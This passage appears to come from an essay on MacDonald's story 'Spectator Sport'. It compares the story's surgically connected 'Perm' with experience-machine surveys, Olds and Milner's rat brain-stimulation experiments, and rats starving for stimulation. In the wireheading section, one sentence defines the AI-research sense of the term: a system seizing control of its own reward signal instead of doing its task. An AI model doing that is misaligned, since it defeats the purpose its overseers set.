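These experiments only partly support MacDonald's picture. They make it believable that refusal would become much less common where plugging in was normal and the real world was in bad shape, but they don't suggest that it would disappear. Even when De Brigard's students imagined having spent their whole lives inside the machine, about half wanted to leave when they knew little about the alternative. If the people of 2350 were like them, many would end up in the Lobotomy Division. The surveys also measure what people say about an imaginary choice, which may not match what they would do after forty years of Temp.

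### Wireheading

Real experiments on brain stimulation became famous a few years after the story appeared. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University in Montreal reported tests on fifteen rats with thin wire electrodes in their brains. Each rat was in a box with a lever it could press to send a small electric current through the electrode. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, pressed the lever again and again, while some with electrodes elsewhere ignored or avoided it. One of the septal rats pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours, but almost stopped when Olds and Milner switched off the current.

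Handriss says people finally began to use "the secrets" in 1954, the same year as the rat experiment. This is a coincidence, because MacDonald published the story four years earlier.

Researchers first called these parts of the brain pleasure centers. Later researchers, notably the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, have argued that stimulation can make an animal want more of it without enjoying it much. Either way, the rats got a reward without finding food, water or a mate. Getting a reward this way is now called wireheading, a word from Larry Niven's science fiction, where addicts run a current into their brains. AI researchers also use the word for a system that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. The reviews of "Spectator Sport" describe no thinking machine in the story.

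A Perm resembles wireheading in being a surgical connection that people want more than anything else, but it provides a story as well as pleasure. Olds and Milner's rats received only a current, apparently with no sense of being somewhere else or doing something. World Senseways gives its customers horses, guns and dark streets, so they have something to see, touch and follow, which they wouldn't need if an electrode in the right part of the brain supplied the pleasure directly. Its crew also prepares the eyes, hands and feet during surgery, which a company selling only pleasure could leave alone.

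The Perm is much closer to Nozick's machine than to Olds and Milner's lever. Its customers want adventures, a more ordinary wish than wanting a current in the brain, but World Senseways gives them only the experience of adventure.

MacDonald did, though, anticipate a problem that later appeared in the laboratory, which is that subjects may neglect to eat when they can have pleasure instead. In his story, World Senseways has a Feeder Division. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats an hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats pressed for stimulation so much that they starved.
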